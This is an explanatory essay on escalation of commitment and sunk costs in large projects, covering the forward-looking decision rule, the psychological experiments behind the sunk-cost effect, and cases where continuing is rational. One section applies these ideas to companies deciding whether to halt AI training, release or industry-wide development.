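# Escalation of commitment and sunk costs in large technology projects

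## What counts as a sunk cost, and when stopping is the better choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more money, time or effort into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists and management scholars have studied it since the 1970s, in role-playing experiments and in the records of real projects, from supersonic aircraft to nuclear power stations. One proposed cause is sunk costs, which are money, time or effort already spent that can't be recovered. People who have spent a great deal often seem unwilling to stop, and a common explanation is that stopping would feel like wasting what they had already spent.

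Large technology projects are prone to escalation of commitment because they spend heavily for years before they earn anything, and they often get bad news partway through. In the newest case, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing for artificial intelligence and cannot recover some of that money. Would this unrecoverable spending bias them, or their governments, against stopping if evidence appeared that the technology was dangerous? Answering that requires knowing what an unbiased decision-maker would do, which takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

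### The costs that count

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) adapts an example from the economist Richard Thaler's *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice* (1980). A man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. As they get ready to leave, a blizzard begins. The winner decides to stay home, but his friend protests that he doesn't want to waste his $12. The $12 is gone whether or not he goes, so it shouldn't affect his decision. If the storm would be more unpleasant than the game would be enjoyable, he should stay home too.

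The British government's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book* (2026), applies the same principle to roads and schools. It defines sunk costs as costs already incurred that cannot be changed, and forbids officials to include them when comparing options. The comparison should include avoidable costs, meaning any future costs that stopping now would save.

*The Green Book* says officials should still consider what else they could do with things they have already paid for, such as selling them or putting them to another use. Economists call the value of the best forgone alternative an opportunity cost. For a project's assets, this is the salvage value, or what the assets would sell for or be worth in another use if the project stopped. If a $10 million machine would resell for $6 million, only $4 million is a sunk cost. Keeping the machine in the project means giving up the other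 $6 million.

Thaler's *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* summarizes his earlier findings that consumers often pay attention to sunk costs when they shouldn't and give opportunity costs too little weight compared with out-of-pocket costs. In a failing project, both mistakes favor continuing, because people treat past spending as a reason to go on and underestimate what the remaining resources could achieve elsewhere.

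### The forward-looking rule, in numbers

Put together, the definitions give a rule. Continue only if

*expected future benefit − avoidable cost > salvage value.*

Suppose a bus company is building its own ticketing system. The directors approved it on an estimate of $4 million, expecting benefits worth $6 million. They have spent $2 million, and the contractor now wants another $3 million to finish. Meanwhile, passengers have started paying by phone, which cuts the expected benefit to $3.5 million. The directors should stop, because finishing would gain them $0.5 million ($3.5 million in benefits minus the $3 million still to be spent), while stopping would bring in $0.8 million from selling the equipment.

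Now change the amount already spent and nothing else.

| Already spent | Overall result if they finish | Overall result if they stop | Advantage of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | +$0.3 million | +$0.6 million | $0.3 million |
| $2 million | −$1.5 million | −$1.2 million | $0.3 million |
| $20 million | −$19.5 million | −$19.2 million | $0.3 million |

The bottom row is by far the most painful position, and a board in it would probably find it hardest to stop. But the last column is the same in every row, because both choices include the same past spending, which cancels out.

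In real projects, more spending usually means that more of the system has been built. Suppose the directors had spent $4 million and needed only $1 million more. Finishing would then gain them $2.5 million, against $0.8 million for stopping, so they should finish, even though the project as a whole would lose $1.5 million. A project can be worth completing even if nobody should have started it. Past spending matters here only because it reduces the work that remains.

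This makes "we have come too far to stop" an ambiguous remark. In 1981 the US Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a very expensive canal project, and Senator Denton argued that to end it after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". As Arkes and Blumer point out, the $1.1 billion is no argument at all. The argument he needed was about the cost of the remaining work and the worth of the finished canal. (They concede that the senators may have had other motives. Even so, Denton evidently expected the sunk-cost argument to persuade people.)

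One nuclear executive hoped to get "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents could challenge a plant's licence, on the theory that nobody in their right mind would stop it then. This reasoning is not necessarily irrational, though critics have called it that. The money spent on the concrete is sunk, but having the concrete in place lowers the cost of finishing the plant, so even an unbiased regulator might let it go ahead.

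Contracts can change whether stopping is the better choice. Transport Scotland's *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016) also treats as sunk any costs that an organisation has irrevocably committed to before the appraisal. A clearer term for these is committed spending, meaning future payments already promised by contract, some of which are due even if the buyer never uses what it ordered. Suppose the bus company owes its contractor $1 million of the remaining $3 million whatever it decides, so only $2 million is avoidable. Finishing would then gain $1.5 million, which is more than the $0.8 million salvage value, so the better choice changes from stopping to finishing. Money already spent cannot change the decision by itself, which is one reason to keep it separate from committed spending. Another is that the parties can sometimes renegotiate a contract.

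The benefit in the rule is an expected benefit, meaning an average over the possible outcomes. The bus company's $3.5 million, for example, could be an even chance of $7 million or nothing. If a cheap trial would reveal which outcome to expect, continuing the project long enough to run it may be worth more than a simple calculation would show. Economists call the difference option value.

### Overruns, escalation and the sunk-cost effect

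People often run three different things together when a big project goes wrong, and the bus company can illustrate each of them.

*Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) defines a cost overrun as the actual cost minus the estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate. The ticketing system was estimated at $4 million and would end up costing $5 million, an overrun of 25%. The overrun alone is no reason to stop, because if the expected benefit had stayed at $6 million, spending the last $3 million would clearly still have been right.

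The size of a cost overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) records a dispute over this with the managers of two bridge-and-tunnel projects, the Great Belt link within Denmark and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden. The managers wanted to measure from a later budget, drawn up after politicians had approved design changes. The book uses the estimate at the decision to build, because that was the information decision-makers had when they chose. Even this baseline can hide part of the cost growth. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* points out that the parties have sometimes committed themselves well before the formal decision, a situation it calls lock-in, and that estimates at that earlier "real" decision are usually lower.

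Escalation of commitment means that the directors keep paying the contractor after learning that the benefit no longer justifies finishing the project, whatever their reason. They might be protecting their reputations or hoping that passengers will change their minds, or they might know something that outsiders don't.

The sunk-cost effect, one possible cause of escalation, is a greater willingness to continue a project because more has been spent on it, with future prospects held equal. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) pooled 98 measurements of the effect. They describe it as one of several drivers of escalation and criticize researchers for confusing it with others, such as the pull of a nearly complete project.

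The sunk cost effect can occur without escalation. Roth and colleagues distinguish utilisation decisions from progress decisions. In a utilisation decision, the buyer has already paid in full and must decide whether to use the purchase, like the friend with the football ticket. In a progress decision, somebody must put in more money or lose what the project was meant to deliver. Only progress decisions can lead to a failing project that keeps receiving money, so evidence about theatre tickets and snowstorms does not apply directly to power stations.

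Demonstrating the sunk-cost effect requires varying past spending while holding future costs and benefits fixed, as in the table above. An experimenter can do this, but the history of a single real project almost never allows such a comparison, because as spending mounts, the remaining cost falls and the managers' reputations become more tied to the result. A company that pressed on after bad news has escalated, but it is usually much harder to tell whether sunk costs were the reason.

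### Where the terms came from

The management literature on escalation begins with Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), which used a simulated business investment with 240 students to study the "escalating commitment" of its subtitle. Staw argued that bad results may lead decision-makers to invest more, when one would expect them to change course. The term "sunk-cost effect" came from economics, where Thaler used it in 1980 for a narrower pattern in which people who have paid for the right to use something will use it more, other things being equal. In 1985, Arkes and Blumer widened it to cover any endeavour into which people have put money, effort or time.

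The third phrase, the "Concorde fallacy", came from an argument among biologists about how animals care for their young, according to Coleman and Gross (1991) in *Parental Investment Theory*. Robert Trivers proposed in 1972 that parents should act to waste as little as possible of their past investment in offspring. Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle objected in 1976, comparing this to the Concorde airliner, on which the British government seemed to keep spending because of what it had already spent. Other biologists soon wrote of animals that "commit the Concorde fallacy". Curio (1987), in *Animal Decision-making and the 'Concorde Fallacy'*, gives the correct guide as expected future benefits minus the cost of completing the task, which is the left-hand side of the rule above.

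Coleman and Gross thought the phrase "sunk cost" misleading for animals. In a typical test, some birds lay two eggs and others lay four, and the experimenter removes two eggs from the larger clutches so that every bird guards two. If the birds that began with four defended the nest more fiercely, researchers had concluded that they were honouring a sunk cost. But producing and incubating four eggs wears a bird out. She can expect fewer young in later years, so her present eggs are worth more to her relative to future ones, and defending them harder is the right choice.

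This is consistent with the forward-looking rule, because the past still matters only through its effect on the future. A company that has used up its borrowing capacity on one project is in much the same position as the bird. It has fewer alternatives, so its persistence may be based on a fair assessment of its remaining options, even though an observer could easily mistake it for attachment to past spending.

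### Four kinds of halt in AI

For an AI company, the equivalent of the bus company's bad news is evidence that a system is more dangerous than its makers believed. A call to halt could then mean at least four things, each with a different mix of sunk, avoidable and reusable costs.

The smallest kind of stop is halting a training run, the process in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to produce a model. The chip time and electricity used so far are sunk, but the chips are not, because the company can use them for another run or for inference, which means running finished models for users. Engineers also save copies of a model during training, so they can often resume later. The main loss is time, unless the company has no other use for its chips.

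By the time a company considers halting the release of an AI model, it has already paid for training. Inference is the main avoidable cost left, so release is financially worthwhile even for a company with no sunk-cost bias. Suppose release would bring in $500 million and cost $200 million in inference, but testers report a 1% chance that misuse will do $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected external cost, meaning harm to people other than the decider, is $500 million. Release would lose $200 million once everyone is counted, but a company that expects to pay for none of the damage would still gain $300 million. Neither figure includes the cost of training, so an outsider could not conclude from the release alone that sunk costs were to blame.

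Data-centre construction is the closest parallel to building a canal or a nuclear plant. Money spent on ground works and concrete is sunk, and long contracts for power and equipment may require further payments even if the project stops. But a data centre is less specialised than a canal. It can run existing models or ordinary cloud computing, so a warning about one new model need not be a reason to stop construction.

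The largest stopping decision would be a halt to the whole industry's development of more capable models, by law or by agreement. This would change salvage values. One company that gives up can sell its chips to a rival, but if every developer stops at once, rivals no longer buy chips for training, and the price depends on how many chips inference can use. Suppliers and lenders would share the losses. However, a company that halts alone loses ground to its competitors, and a common halt mostly avoids this. The same warning could therefore make continuing better for each company on its own and stopping better for all of them together, even if every company ignored what it had already spent.

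## Why people put more money into failing projects: the experiments

Psychologists have tested four explanations of escalation of commitment, usually by giving two groups the same failing project, changing one fact about its past for one group, and seeing which group invests more. People may be defending a choice they made themselves, trying not to waste what they have already spent, gambling to escape a loss, or finding it hard to leave something that is nearly finished. More than one explanation can be true at once, and the results of most of the famous experiments fit several.

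### Defending an earlier choice

In his 1976 experiment, Staw asked business students to play a senior finance executive at a company in decline. One group chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for development. The other group read that someone else had already made the choice. The scenario then moved ahead five years. Some students learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept losing money, and the rest learned the opposite. Everyone then had another $20 million to divide between the two divisions.

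Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it far more money than students who had inherited it. Staw attributed this to self-justification, because cutting off the division would mean admitting a mistake, while investing more might still prove the first investment right.

Sunk costs can't explain this result, because the company had spent the same $10 million in every version of the story. The versions differed only in who had made the decision and how it had turned out.

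Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raised a second difficulty in 2009. The students who chose consumer products presumably thought it the better division, but some of those who inherited that choice would have picked the other one. If 60 in 100 students preferred consumer products, the experiment compares a group in which everybody preferred that division with a group in which 40% did not. The first group would give it more money even if none of its members cared about having been right.

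Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, reran the experiment in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. They found no escalation. People gave more money to whichever division looked more promising. The sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because writing about a decision also helps people remember the details. But if people escalate to justify themselves, having to write the justification may be part of what makes them escalate.

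Other attempts have produced conflicting results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, one in a marketing setting that didn't, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results in 2022 when they returned to Staw's design. Most recently, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Personal responsibility probably matters in some settings, but nobody has established which.

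The students in Staw's experiment also made only one follow-up decision, while real projects come up for review many times. Staw and Frederick Fox added more rounds in 1977. The amounts invested did not rise or fall steadily, although participants invested significantly more in the third round than in the second, according to Roth and colleagues.

### Trying not to waste the money

Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk-cost effect with real money at the Ohio University theatre. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of $15 or a reduced price of $13 or $8. The seller described the lower prices as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used.

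| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, the full-price buyers used about a quarter more tickets than the discount buyers. Everyone had decided to buy before learning the price, so only chance could have made the full-price buyers keener on theatre to begin with.

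The design is neat, but the evidence from it is thin. Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither comparison would have reached the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. In the second half of the season, there was no significant difference. The middle row fits the sunk-cost explanation least well. The $13 buyers had paid $5 more than the $8 buyers, yet they used almost the same number of tickets at first and slightly fewer over the whole season. Perhaps any discount, however small, makes a ticket feel less valuable, in which case the amount spent wasn't what mattered.

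A much larger field experiment found no sunk cost effect. Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices, and those who paid more did not use more of it. Roth and colleagues point out that the solution, unlike a ticket for Friday's play, can be stored, so a household could delay using it without wasting anything.

Arkes and Blumer's best-known questionnaire has a different weakness. Students imagined buying a $100 ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket was refundable. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, apparently because they had spent more on it. But Arkes and Blumer later asked other students to imagine that they had won a free trip from a radio station and could pick either one. These students also expected to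 prefer Wisconsin, and 44 of 86 chose Michigan. They had no sunk cost, so something else must have attracted them to the $100 trip. They may have taken the price as a sign of quality, even though they were told they would enjoy Wisconsin more.

The same question also gave different results with different students. When Arkes and Blumer put it to 181 others, only about a third chose Michigan. (The share was much the same among economics students, who had studied sunk costs that term, as among psychology students who had never taken an economics course.)

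Another of their questions uses two identical products, so a higher price can't suggest better quality. You buy a TV dinner on sale for $3, then buy a second one at the full price of $5 for a friend, who cancels after you have cooked both. You can eat only one and must throw the other away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 would eat the $3 one. Most students therefore ignored the sunk cost, but nearly all of those with a preference chose the more expensive dinner.

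Arkes and Blumer took this as evidence that people don't want to appear wasteful, and later work gives the idea some support. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three scenarios that Arkes had published in 1996 and replicated the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as the most important reason for their choice.

The sunk cost effect may not apply to every kind of investment. An early finding suggested that people also stick with choices that took mental effort, but Ross Otto failed several times to reproduce it in 2010.

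### The plane that was 90% finished

The experiment closest to a failing technology project is also one of the hardest to interpret. Students imagined running an airline company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a plane that radar also couldn't detect and that was faster and far more economical. Asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish its plane, 41 of 48 students said yes. Another group read about the same rival plane, but their company had not started its own, and an employee suggested spending its last $1 million on such a project. In this group, 10 of 60 agreed.

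In the first group 85% said yes, compared with 17% in the second. Arkes and Blumer realized that the second group might have pictured an inferior plane, since it would cost only $1 million in total. So they asked a third group about a new project costing $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

| Version of the story | Already spent | Still to spend | Total cost of the plane | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
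| 90% complete | about $9–10 million | about $1 million | about $10 million | 41 of 48 |
| New, small | nothing | $1 million | $1 million | 10 of 60 |
| New, large | nothing | $10 million | $10 million | 10 of 60 |

Neither new project is a fair comparison with the first row. The small one costs the same to finish but may yield a worse plane. The large one yields a comparable plane but costs ten times as much to finish. Someone who ignored sunk costs could reasonably finish the first project and reject the other two if they thought even an inferior plane would bring in more than $1 million. The rival plane is strong enough to make that doubtful, so 85% still looks too high. But we can't tell from the answers how much of the gap comes from the money already spent and how much from having a plane that is nine-tenths built.

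In 1990, Howard Garland found that people's willingness to put more money into a project rose linearly with the proportion of the budget already spent. In his scenarios, though, projects that had used more of their budget were also closer to completion. Donald Conlon and Garland argued in 1993 that researchers had been mistaking the effect of being close to completion for a sunk-cost effect. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary spending and progress independently, for example by describing one project that has used 90% of its budget but is only half built, and another that is nearly done after using very little.

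People may put more money into a nearly finished project because they are responding sensibly to the smaller remaining cost, or because they want to finish it even when that cost is more than the result is worth. To separate these explanations, an experiment must vary the percentage complete while keeping the remaining cost in dollars the same.

Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among people whose company had nearly finished the plane and 34 among those whose company hadn't started. The researchers couldn't tell whether the optimism led to the spending or the reverse. A nearly finished plane might also really have a better chance than one that has only been suggested.

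If spending does raise people's estimates of a project's chance of success, they can escalate even when their arithmetic is correct. Suppose that success would earn $16 million and finishing would cost $6 million. At a 34% chance of success, the expected benefit is about $5.4 million, so the company should stop. At 41%, it is about $6.6 million, so the company should finish. A director whose estimate had risen from 34% to 41% because of past spending would choose to finish, even after leaving sunk costs out of the calculation as the rule requires.

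### Gambling to escape a loss

The third explanation comes from prospect theory, a theory of risky choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar matters less than the one before. Going from a $9 million loss to a $10 million loss therefore hurts less than losing the first million. People also feel losses more sharply than gains of the same size, and they give extra weight to outcomes that are certain.

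To see how this leads to escalation, suppose that the pain of a loss grows with its square root. A company has spent $9 million on a project with no salvage value. Finishing it would cost another $7 million, with a 30% chance of earning $16 million and a 70% chance of earning nothing. The average earnings would be $4.8 million, less than the cost of finishing, so the company should stop.

A manager might instead count gains and losses from the beginning of the project. Stopping then means a certain loss of $9 million, with a pain of √9 = 3. Finishing means a 30% chance of breaking even and a 70% chance of losing $16 million in all, with a pain of √16 = 4. The average pain of finishing is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than 3, so the manager prefers to finish.

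A newcomer who had spent nothing would see the same offer as a 30% chance of gaining $9 million and a 70% chance of losing $7 million. With square roots again, the pleasure is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the pain 0.7 × 2.65, or about 1.9, so the newcomer turns it down. The only difference is that the manager has not yet accepted the $9 million as lost.

Arkes and Blumer cite a 1956 study of racetrack betting that fits this pattern. Long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors were behind.

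The management scholar Glen Whyte offered this account in 1986 as an alternative to self-justification. Its advantage is that it can explain why someone would keep funding a failing project that a predecessor started. They have no earlier decision of their own to defend, but they still have to choose between a sure loss and a gamble.

The wish to reduce a loss is harder to separate from a dislike of waste, because anyone with a large sunk cost is also facing a loss. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the outcome is certain. Suppose a company has spent $10 million on a project, and spending another $1 million to finish it would bring in $0.5 million for certain. Finishing would increase the loss from $10 million to $10.5 million, so a person who only wanted to reduce the loss would stop, but a person who didn't want to waste the first $10 million might finish anyway. Questions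 like the one about the radar-proof plane leave the chance of success open, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

### How big is the effect?

The result of a single questionnaire may depend on its wording or on the students who answered it, so pooling many studies gives a steadier estimate. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies of what makes people escalate, most of them on sunk costs, self-justification and nearness to completion. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money and time. However, that finding combines every kind of study, including many with the same problem as the plane question.

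Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, focused on 20 sunk-cost experiments. They found a large average effect, which was stronger when the story was about an information technology project. These experiments are evidence of how people respond to stories about software, not of how software projects go. One possible reason for the difference is that half-written software is hard to inspect, so people easily believe a claim that it is nearly done. If so, part of the difference would be a completion effect.

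Roth and colleagues found a more moderate effect. Across 62 measurements of project decisions, people with higher sunk costs were more willing to continue by 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary within a group), with a margin of error from 0.27 to 0.62. With an effect of 0.44, a randomly chosen person from the high-spending group would be more willing to continue than a randomly chosen person from the low-spending group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

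The plane question is the most quoted demonstration, but its effect is unusually large. Converted to the same scale, the effect is about 1.9, more than four times the average.

Even 0.44 may be too high, because striking results are easier to publish than null ones, which would push the average up. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take about 75 more measurements showing no effect to lower the figure for projects to 0.2, which is usually considered small. That is more measurements than they had found, so unpublished null results alone probably don't account for the whole effect. But the calculation doesn't show how much selective publication has inflated it. They also found that results varied enormously between experiments, and a minority showed the opposite effect.

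One result counts against the suspicion that confounding factors alone produce the sunk-cost effect. If they did, experiments that failed to control for them should show larger effects. In project decisions, those experiments showed somewhat smaller effects, although the evidence for this difference was weak.

### When the money is real

In most of these experiments, people say what they would do with imaginary money. In 2007 Friedman and colleagues instead built a computer game in which players sailed between islands and dug for treasure. Sailing and digging both used up a limited budget, and the cost of reaching an island was sunk once the player got there. A player who honoured sunk costs would dig for longer on islands that had cost more to reach. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

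Białek and colleagues describe an even more direct comparison, made in 2020 by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral. The same participants showed a sunk-cost effect when they answered the usual hypothetical questions and the reverse effect when they made actual choices in the laboratory, so what people say they would do about a failing investment doesn't necessarily predict what they do.

Other experiments have found some evidence that people honour sunk costs. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work at a task to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a better one. The new lottery was better in a way that left no good reason to refuse, yet 23% kept the ticket they had worked for. The endowment effect, a tendency to value something more because you own it, explained only about a third of these refusals. The rest, roughly 15% of participants,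 may have been honouring the work they had put in. The Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories reran the same published experiments in 2014, also found a small effect in a hypothetical choice. People were more willing to sit through a freezing football game if they imagined having paid for the ticket than if it had been free.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have reported the effect in venture capital and in online penny auctions, where the losers must pay too. A well-known case is American professional basketball, where teams take turns choosing new players and an early pick is a large investment. Staw and Ha Hoang found in 1995 that teams gave early picks more playing time, and kept them longer, than their performance could explain. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber reanalysed the data in 1999 and found the same pattern, but weaker. These studies cover professionals with a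 lot at stake, but nobody assigned the players to teams at random, and coaches who watch a player train every day may know things that don't show up in the statistics.

### From students to boards and ministers

Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students familiar with economic decisions. They warn that student samples may lead researchers to overestimate how strongly sunk costs drive escalation. In their analysis, non-students showed smaller effects in project decisions, but the difference was inconclusive after they controlled for other factors.

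Expertise seems to help in some experiments but not in others. Fennema and Perkins (2008) found that accountants and MBA students made better decisions than psychology students about whether to continue a real estate project. Garland and colleagues (1990) found no sunk-cost effect among petroleum experts deciding whether to keep drilling. This might be because a series of dry wells, besides costing money, shows that the area probably has no oil, which a geologist would recognize. However, trained bank employees showed the effect in a question about a holiday they had already paid for. Across all the experiments, Roth and colleagues found no clear benefit from a background in business or economics. Knowing the subject of the decision may protect people better than knowing the definition of a sunk cost.

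Laboratory experiments may also understate the problem. In project decisions, the effect was larger when more time passed between the first investment and the next, and nuclear plants and aircraft take years to complete. Boards and cabinets decide in groups, and researchers have found escalation in groups as well as individuals. In experiments on public spending, participants chose more as they did in the business stories when the experimenters presented the decision in terms of losses. Ministers who have to defend a cancelled project in parliament will usually hear it described that way.

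Most laboratory participants also have nobody watching them, while directors and ministers have careers to think about. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, found that observers trusted people who escalated and gave them 29% more money to look after than people who did not. A leader who persists with a failing project may therefore benefit even if sunk costs do not influence the decision.

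The best estimate is that past spending has a modest effect on decisions to continue. If the laboratory average is right, and a group of 100 people would otherwise split evenly over whether to finish a project, heavy past spending would raise the number in favour from 50 to about 67. If the true effect is nearer 0.2 of a standard deviation, which is plausible given the failures to find the effect with real money, the number would rise to about 58. That is enough to change the outcome of a close vote. But it would not persuade most boards to finish a project they clearly understood to be worth much less than the cost of completing it, unless the spending had also distorted their beliefs about its prospects.

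## Why continuing can be rational for the person deciding

A manager who keeps funding a project after bad news may be acting rationally. Continuing is rational when the future gains the decision-maker expects for themselves exceed the avoidable costs plus the salvage value. But the decision-maker is often spending someone else's money, so a choice can be sensible for a manager and bad for the company, or sensible for shareholders and bad for lenders.

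### The overrun trap

Suppose a company expects a new factory to cost $100 million and be worth $120 million. After the company has spent $80 million, its engineers report that finishing will take another $80 million instead of the planned $20 million. The half-built factory has no salvage value. Finishing is still right, because the company would pay $80 million for something worth $120 million. It will have spent a total of $160 million and lost $40 million.

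The same thing can happen again. The company spends $60 million of the second $80 million, and the engineers then find that the remaining work will cost $90 million.

| Review | Already spent | Estimated cost to finish | Gain from finishing instead of stopping | Overall result if that estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $100 million | $20 million | +$20 million |
| First overrun | $80 million | $80 million | $40 million | −$40 million |
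| Second overrun | $140 million | $90 million | $30 million | −$110 million |

At every review the board makes the right choice on the figures in front of it, and the total loss has no upper limit.

The board can avoid this by doubting the estimates. At the first overrun, the expected total cost has risen by 60%. If the remaining work also runs 60% over its estimate, it will cost $128 million, and the company should stop. A board that has just seen one estimate fail badly and takes the next at face value is making a forecasting error unrelated to sunk costs.

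The trap benefits contractors and anyone who wanted the factory built and offered a low first estimate to get it started, while the owners lose. A board in this position would still stop once the cost of finishing rose above $120 million, however much it had already spent, and a newly appointed board would make the same decision.

### When stopping is expensive too

Cancelling a project can bring its own costs, such as lawsuits and lost investment. The standard example is Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver. Staw and Jerry Ross called it a prototype of escalation because its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion and its organisers expected to lose $311 million.

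Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, disagreed. They interviewed William Bennett, the premier of British Columbia, who had wanted the fair to bring investment and restore confidence after a recession, aims that mattered more than a loss on ticket sales. The cost of stopping also rose quickly, and Bennett told them, "There's a point where you can't stop." In April 1984 the fair's chairman, Jim Pattison, recommended cancelling unless the building unions settled a dispute. He put the write-off at about $80 million plus some lawsuits, against about $950 million if they carried on to the end of 1985. By the summer of 1985 a newspaper headline described the fair as "as Costly to Kill as to Save".

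This defence is only partly convincing. Bennett had staked his career on the fair, and he admitted he had never tried to put a figure on the benefits. A consultant had predicted $2.8 billion of economic activity, but some of that money would have been spent on other things in the province anyway. Pattison's figures instead support deciding early, since most of the $950 million would have been spent between the two dates.

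In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues had earlier built a computer simulation of the Expo case, intended to produce escalation without any error by the manager. The simulated manager expects a 48-month project to cost $500,000 and bring in $750,000, but it loses money every month. The manager forecasts the totals by averaging the original estimates with the recent trend, giving the original estimates less weight as time passes, and so doesn't expect a loss until month 17. From then on, the manager compares the net cost of finishing with the cost of stopping, finds that stopping costs more, and continues to the end.

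The simulation's first 17 months are a good account of someone delaying in good faith. Somebody who trusts a careful study shouldn't abandon it after one bad month. Continuing in the later months is harder to defend. In the simulation's equations, the cost of stopping is the money already spent, minus the benefits already received, plus a cancellation penalty that never exceeds $25,000. Late in the project, nearly all of that cost is past losses.

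Past losses cancelled out of the bus company's comparison, but they only partly cancel here. Halfway through, the original $500,000 estimate still has about a third of the weight in the forecast, so past spending counts in full as a cost of stopping but only about two-thirds as a cost of finishing. A manager who had lost more would therefore be more willing to continue, even with the same future ahead. This is the sunk-cost effect, which the simulation was meant to do without.

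### Paying to find out

To finish developing a battery, a company needs $10 million for a test and $40 million for a production line. The battery has a 25% chance of working and earning $100 million, and otherwise it earns nothing. If the company commits the whole $50 million now, it will get back $25 million on average, so it should apparently stop.

The company can pay for the test alone and build the production line only if the battery passes. The test costs $10 million and gives the company a 25% chance of gaining $60 million, which is worth $15 million on average, so it is worth running. The option value comes from the spread of possible results. If the battery were certain to earn $25 million, its average earnings would be the same, but the test would provide no useful information and the company should stop.

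In a 2007 version of a paper, quoted in the online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon point out that a large loss can be a sign that a project's returns vary widely. Wide variation raises option value, so an unexpectedly large loss may justify paying for one more stage.

Option value doesn't justify paying indefinitely. Suppose the test is inconclusive and the chance of success falls to 15%. A second $10 million test would then be worth only $9 million on average, so the company should give up. A company that is paying for information sets a small budget, runs a test that the project could fail, and stops if the project fails. If it orders test after test without changing its plans, option value is a poor explanation for why it continues. The owners gain from a worthwhile test and normally nobody loses, unless the testing endangers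 outsiders, as it might with a dangerous AI system.

Option value can also favour a pause. Pindyck, in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, notes that a firm that invests in new capacity gives up the chance to wait for information about the likely returns. If a rival were going to publish the results of the same battery test in six months, the company could wait and pay nothing for the test, and its gamble would be worth $15 million instead of $5 million. The need to learn more is a reason to continue only if the information won't arrive without the extra work, or if waiting is expensive.

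### What past spending reveals

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that in many situations it is rational to let sunk costs influence a decision. One reason it gives is that the amount someone has already spent without success is evidence about how much more they will need to spend to succeed.

Suppose a chemist knows that exactly one of ten compounds works. Each costs $1 million to test, and the working one is worth $4 million. She shouldn't begin, because finding it takes 5.5 tests on average. But if she has already tested eight without success, she should go on, because she needs at most two more tests, and 1.5 on average. Each failed test raised the chance that the next one would succeed.

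In other cases, such as drilling for oil, past failures can be a reason to stop because they lower the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Say there is an even chance that a field contains oil, and that if it does, each well has a 50% chance of striking it. The first well then has a 25% chance of success. After one dry well, the chance for the next falls to about 17%, and after three, to about 6%.

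According to the 2007 version of the paper, past spending is irrelevant to a firm's choice only if the chance that the next dollar will finish the project never changes. That is a good correction to the textbook rule, but it doesn't favour persistence in general. It would support a manager who continued after failures that had ruled out wrong answers, but not after failures that made the whole idea look doubtful.

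McAfee and colleagues also point to limits on money and time. A company that had $60 million and has spent $50 million can't switch to a better project that costs $30 million, so finishing may be the best use of the remaining $10 million. Someone two years from retirement has little time to benefit from learning a new line of work. Persistence caused by a lack of money should disappear once the company can borrow or a cheap alternative comes along.

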